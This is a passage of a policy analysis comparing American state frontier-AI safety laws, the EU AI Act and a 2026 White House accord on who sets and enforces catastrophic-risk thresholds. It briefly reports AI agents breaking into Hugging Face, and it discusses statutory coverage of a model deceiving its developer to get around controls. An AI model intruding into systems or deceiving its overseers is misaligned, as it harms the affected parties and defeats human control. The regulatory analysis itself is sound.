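OpenAI's 2024 letter gives some idea of what the companies wanted from Congress. In it, OpenAI said lawmakers had proposed a series of bills to regulate frontier models, and cited one it had endorsed, which would give the new US AI Safety Institute congressional backing. OpenAI also supported bills to expand access to research computing and improve AI education. As the letter describes them, none of the three would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. Even a company that sincerely prefers federal rules to state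 ones can benefit if no federal rules are passed.

Britain is harder for both sides to explain. In July 2024, less than two months after the Seoul summit, the Labour Party won an election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill to do this. On the stopgap view, a law should have followed. But the Seoul commitments had already been public for weeks when Labour made its promise, so they evidently did not persuade the party that a law was unnecessary. Either something else changed its priorities, or the commitments made it more comfortable with delay once it was in office.

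Federal inaction helped produce state laws. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic said that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for others "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". California might not have enacted SB 53 if Congress had passed even a modest law in 2024.

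Some people in Washington want federal law to override the state laws, which is called federal preemption, without first agreeing on a replacement. After the Senate rejected the proposed moratorium in July 2025, President Trump used an executive order that December to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may make other states more cautious.

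Congress could also adopt SB 53 as the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no minimum safety measures. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set standards, which could draw on best practices from industry commitments. The objection is important because New York and Illinois can exceed SB 53 while it is a state law. If a federal version overrode state laws, no state could demand more than companies were doing voluntarily in 2025.

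OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The request is consistent with the preference for federal rules it expressed in 2024. According to a summary by Cobo, a software vendor and not a strong source, OpenAI has also urged California to strengthen SB 53 and now sees state laws as a foundation for national ones. If this is accurate, it is a large change, because OpenAI had argued against a patchwork of state laws. But the break-in seems a more likely cause of the change than promises OpenAI had made three years earlier.

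### Whether the laws would have come anyway

Europe would almost certainly have passed the AI Act without the commitments, since it was already on its way. California is less clear, but its legislature was interested in AI safety long before the commitments. In 2018 it endorsed the Asilomar Principles, 23 principles for managing AI that researchers had drawn up the year before. The Assembly's 2024 analysis of SB 1047 discusses these principles and two open letters from the first half of 2023. One letter called for a pause in training the largest models, and the other compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The principles and both letters came before the White House commitments and could have led to a bill without them.

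The other obvious explanations are public pressure and incidents. Polls showed strong support for regulation throughout, but that support does not explain why one bill failed and a weaker one passed a year later. The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They could have contributed to the California laws on auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026, but legislators had started work on SB 813 by April 2025.

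California's two attempts are a rough test of whether the commitments led to the laws. Wiener argued both times that his bill would codify what companies had promised. The 2024 bill still failed, so the commitments alone cannot explain why the 2025 bill passed. Its lighter duties, the expert report and Anthropic's support are all better explanations.

However, more companies had also published frontier safety policies by the time SB 53 passed. Few had done so when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the Seoul deadline led several others to publish, so the legislature could truthfully call such policies an industry practice. The Seoul commitments may therefore have helped SB 53 pass, because a rival that published nothing could now put more companies at a disadvantage. Two bills are too few to separate this effect from the others.

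Legislators would also have had other templates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, and the Assembly analysis quotes it at length. California could have required companies to follow that framework, or borrowed more from Europe. The law would probably have been different, perhaps with less about capability thresholds, which come mainly from company policies.

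The commitments seem to have influenced the content of the laws more than whether they passed. Companies had not promised most of what California legislators cut or Newsom vetoed, such as mandatory audits, large fines and a state body with power to set rules. This fits the idea from the survey experiments that a voluntary practice makes it easier to require that practice and harder to require more. But companies would have fought audits and fines even without the commitments, and Illinois required audits although companies had not promised them.

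## Who decides under the new laws

American legislators have defined which AI disasters count as catastrophic, but they let companies decide how much risk of such a disaster to accept. The European Union also lets companies decide first, but its executive body, the European Commission, can overrule them. Neither the American states nor the EU requires companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

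California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will not require safety frameworks or audits until 2028. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

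The table compares the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with three American texts: AGORA's copy of SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Decision | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm? | The statute: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California | The Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, and the code names risks that every signatory must assess |
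| Where does the threshold lie? | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides and must justify its choice to the Commission |
| Has a model crossed it? | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides, but the Commission can test the model itself |
| May the company release the model? | The company decides | The company decides, once it has filed a disclosure statement | The company decides, once it has filed a disclosure statement | The company decides, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
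| Who audits? | No audit required | No audit required | An independent auditor whom the company hires each year, from 2028 | Under the code, outside evaluators whom the company chooses, with exceptions |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

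The three American laws are so similar that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

### Help with biological weapons under the state laws

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide biology graduates through most of a harmless procedure that resembles making a pathogen. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, for example by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Legislators have therefore decided how large a disaster has to be before special rules apply, which is one of the decisions that the voluntary commitments left to companies.

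The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in a similar form. Another AI model of this kind doesn't count as an alternative source, so a company cannot use the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

But the definition contains no probability, so it is unclear whether a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is "material". None of the three laws prohibits a company from creating a catastrophic risk, but a large developer must describe how it sets its thresholds and what safeguards it applies. One company could set its limit at a 10% chance that a malicious graduate would succeed, as in Karnofsky's example, and another could set it at 0.1%. Both would comply with the law if they published their policies and followed them.

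The company also judges whether the model has crossed its threshold, though here the state has more control. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the biological threshold and the company announced the opposite, the attorney general could sue. The company would have a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A court could therefore examine the company's honesty and some of its reasoning, but it could not replace a lax threshold with a stricter one.

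By the time it releases the model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published. Even if the report showed a high biological risk, none of the three statutes would give officials the power to delay the release.

The company could also loosen a threshold in its framework and then release a model. Read literally, the 30-day period for publishing changes lets it wait up to a month to justify the change, although the report on the model would probably reveal some of this.

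Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of oversight. This is the one requirement in the two states' laws that resembles a license, but neither statute lets officials reject a filing because they think the model is dangerous. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Failing to file it can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

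### What the state laws add to a company's own policy

Under SB 53, the attorney general can now seek a fine when a large developer fails to comply with its own safety framework. When Anthropic ran tests late, only the company itself judged how serious the delay was.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. A company that committed many violations could pay much more, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. But the penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months. The laws could therefore make companies keep their policies more reliably but be less willing to write demanding ones.

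California and Illinois also protect employees who work on severe safety incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its policy perfectly, and the company may not retaliate. An employee who thinks the biological threshold is too lax can therefore take that concern outside the company, but the attorney general could not use the statute to change the threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from its final law.

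The states also receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. A company in California can specify a different reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to any change. All three states exempt these summaries from public records laws.

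*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) treats the Illinois audit as a significant step beyond self-reported compliance. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and must describe any material failure to comply. The company then publishes a redacted report, and the state is also entitled only to a redacted copy. A private auditor may therefore know more about the company's biological safeguards than the officials who enforce the law.

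The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its biological threshold or had given no usable explanation of how it set the threshold. But the statute would give the auditor no grounds to fail a company that had published a threshold of 10% and kept to it.

New York gave officials more room to add rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. But Wiley's examples concern what companies must disclose, and the office probably could not set a biological threshold under its power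 to implement a transparency law.

Two less prominent clauses in SB 53 also affect who decides. Under one, the California law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a federal agency and a company could displace part of it without a vote in Congress. The other blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois likewise reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. As a result, a city council in San Francisco or Chicago cannot set a stricter biological threshold.

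### The European power to overrule a company

The EU's AI Act, like the American rules, starts with a computing threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, may pose a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce such risks. The code of practice requires signatories to consider whether a model would significantly lower the barriers to biological weapons, but each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable.

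After that, European officials have much more power. A signatory must give its safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. It must also submit a report on each model, normally before release. The Commission can demand more documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a possible systemic risk.

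If testing raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can tell the company to add safeguards. It can also tell the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Act calls these instructions requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The company can take the dispute to the EU's courts.

In the biological example, the Commission could therefore find that a 10% threshold left too much risk and require the company to address it, even if the company had followed its own policy. By the relocation test, this is the clearest difference between the European and American laws. A private company makes the first decision in both places, but only the new European rules let a public body reject it.

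The Commission's power still has limits. Companies don't need its approval before they release a model, so a model could be in use for months before anyone intervenes. If the company had published the weights, people could keep their copies after it withdrew the model. The Commission can order a company to stop offering a model in Europe, but not in the rest of the world, and an epidemic that started elsewhere could still reach Europe.

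It is also unelected, so a resident of Paris who objects to a threshold cannot vote out the officials responsible. In this respect it resembles an independent central bank more than a parliament. This is still quite different from leaving the final decision to the company, because the officials act under a statute and courts can review what they do.

### How authorities have used these powers

There has been little enforcement so far, and neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. In a compliance dispute, the Commission would ordinarily request information first, so an early lack of orders to withdraw models would not show that it was unwilling to issue them.

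The attack on Hugging Face tested California's law, and the state said companies did not have to report it. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident makes this possible. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack can count as the result of a catastrophic risk, but the definition of that risk refers to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

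Illinois has adopted the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York. The shorter deadline would probably not have mattered in the Hugging Face case, because all three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, and a deadline applies only if the company has a duty to report. New York's new office could perhaps fill this gap by requiring companies to report less severe incidents.

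The Federal Trade Commission is using powers older than the new laws. Reuters reported on September 30, 2026, that an official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry does not establish that any company broke the law. The agency can punish deceptive statements, which would include a false claim about testing for biological risks, but it has no general power to license AI models.

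### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. Each company agreed to four layers of controls:

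1. internal controls that track what models can do, from training onwards, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models out of systems they are not meant to enter;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that any problems get fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

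The accord created no new legal duty, and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The companies will meet to agree on standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For biological weapons, this leaves the company to make the main choice, which is what to block. If a company intended its filters to block only complete instructions for making a pathogen, an auditor could confirm that they did so without asking whether they should also block partial instructions.

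In some respects the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024. It sets no thresholds, and no company promises to withhold a model that is too dangerous. It also has far fewer signatories, and Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both earlier texts, did not sign it. But its six signatories have promised to have outside evaluations, while at Seoul companies agreed only to consider them as appropriate. If the six keep that promise soon, the audits could begin well before those that Illinois requires from 2028.

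A broken promise could also have legal consequences. The FTC could treat a false claim about an audit as deceptive. California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could apply too, for example if a covered developer falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its biosecurity controls. A company that openly delayed hiring an auditor would be much harder to punish.

On October 4, after the accord was signed, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials met the signatories. A deadline for the external auditor makes the third promise easier to check, but the accord sets no penalty for missing it.

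Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. The accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. That is much less definite than in 2023, when the White House called its commitments a first step toward binding obligations. Crowell & Moring also see a change of direction within 2026. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government would examine frontier models before their release, while the accord relies on auditors who work with the companies.

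The accord does not replace the state laws. Illinois, for example, lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, but only if the federal document requires equivalent outside audits. A voluntary promise does not meet that condition. If Congress made the accord law and overrode the state laws, companies might have to hire auditors but might no longer have to publish their thresholds.

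### Codified self-regulation or a first rung

The American laws can be read as a form of self-regulation, in that they mainly give official force to decisions companies were already making. Each state requires a company to have a policy and punishes it for breaking that policy, but the company writes the part that determines how much biological risk the public bears. New York's legislature repeated, almost word for word, California's finding that the companies' frameworks were already a best practice.

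New York's 2025 bill included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amended act she signed in March 2026 contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul's objection had some merit, since a company needs to know what counts as unreasonable. But legislators could have defined the limit more precisely instead of leaving it to the company.

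The rival reading is that legislators can build on these laws. In 2024, as Gillian Hadfield said, governments lacked the information to assess the risks of frontier models. The states will now receive risk summaries and incident reports, and they have offices to read them. Later laws can also require more. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modeled substantially on those of California and New York, but Illinois added the audit within a year of SB 53.

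The first reading better describes American law today. The second is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed, because Illinois strengthened the model in the same year that New York weakened its own bill. An extra audit or a shorter reporting deadline would not be enough to confirm it, since a state could keep adding such duties without ever questioning a company's threshold. A rule that let officials reject a threshold, as the Commission in effect can, would be stronger evidence.

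The reviews in the state laws are unlikely to produce such a rule quickly. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. New York's office will begin its yearly reports in January 2028, and Illinois's first report is due by January 2029. The New York and Illinois reports may include recommendations to change the law itself, but the legislature would have to pass those changes.
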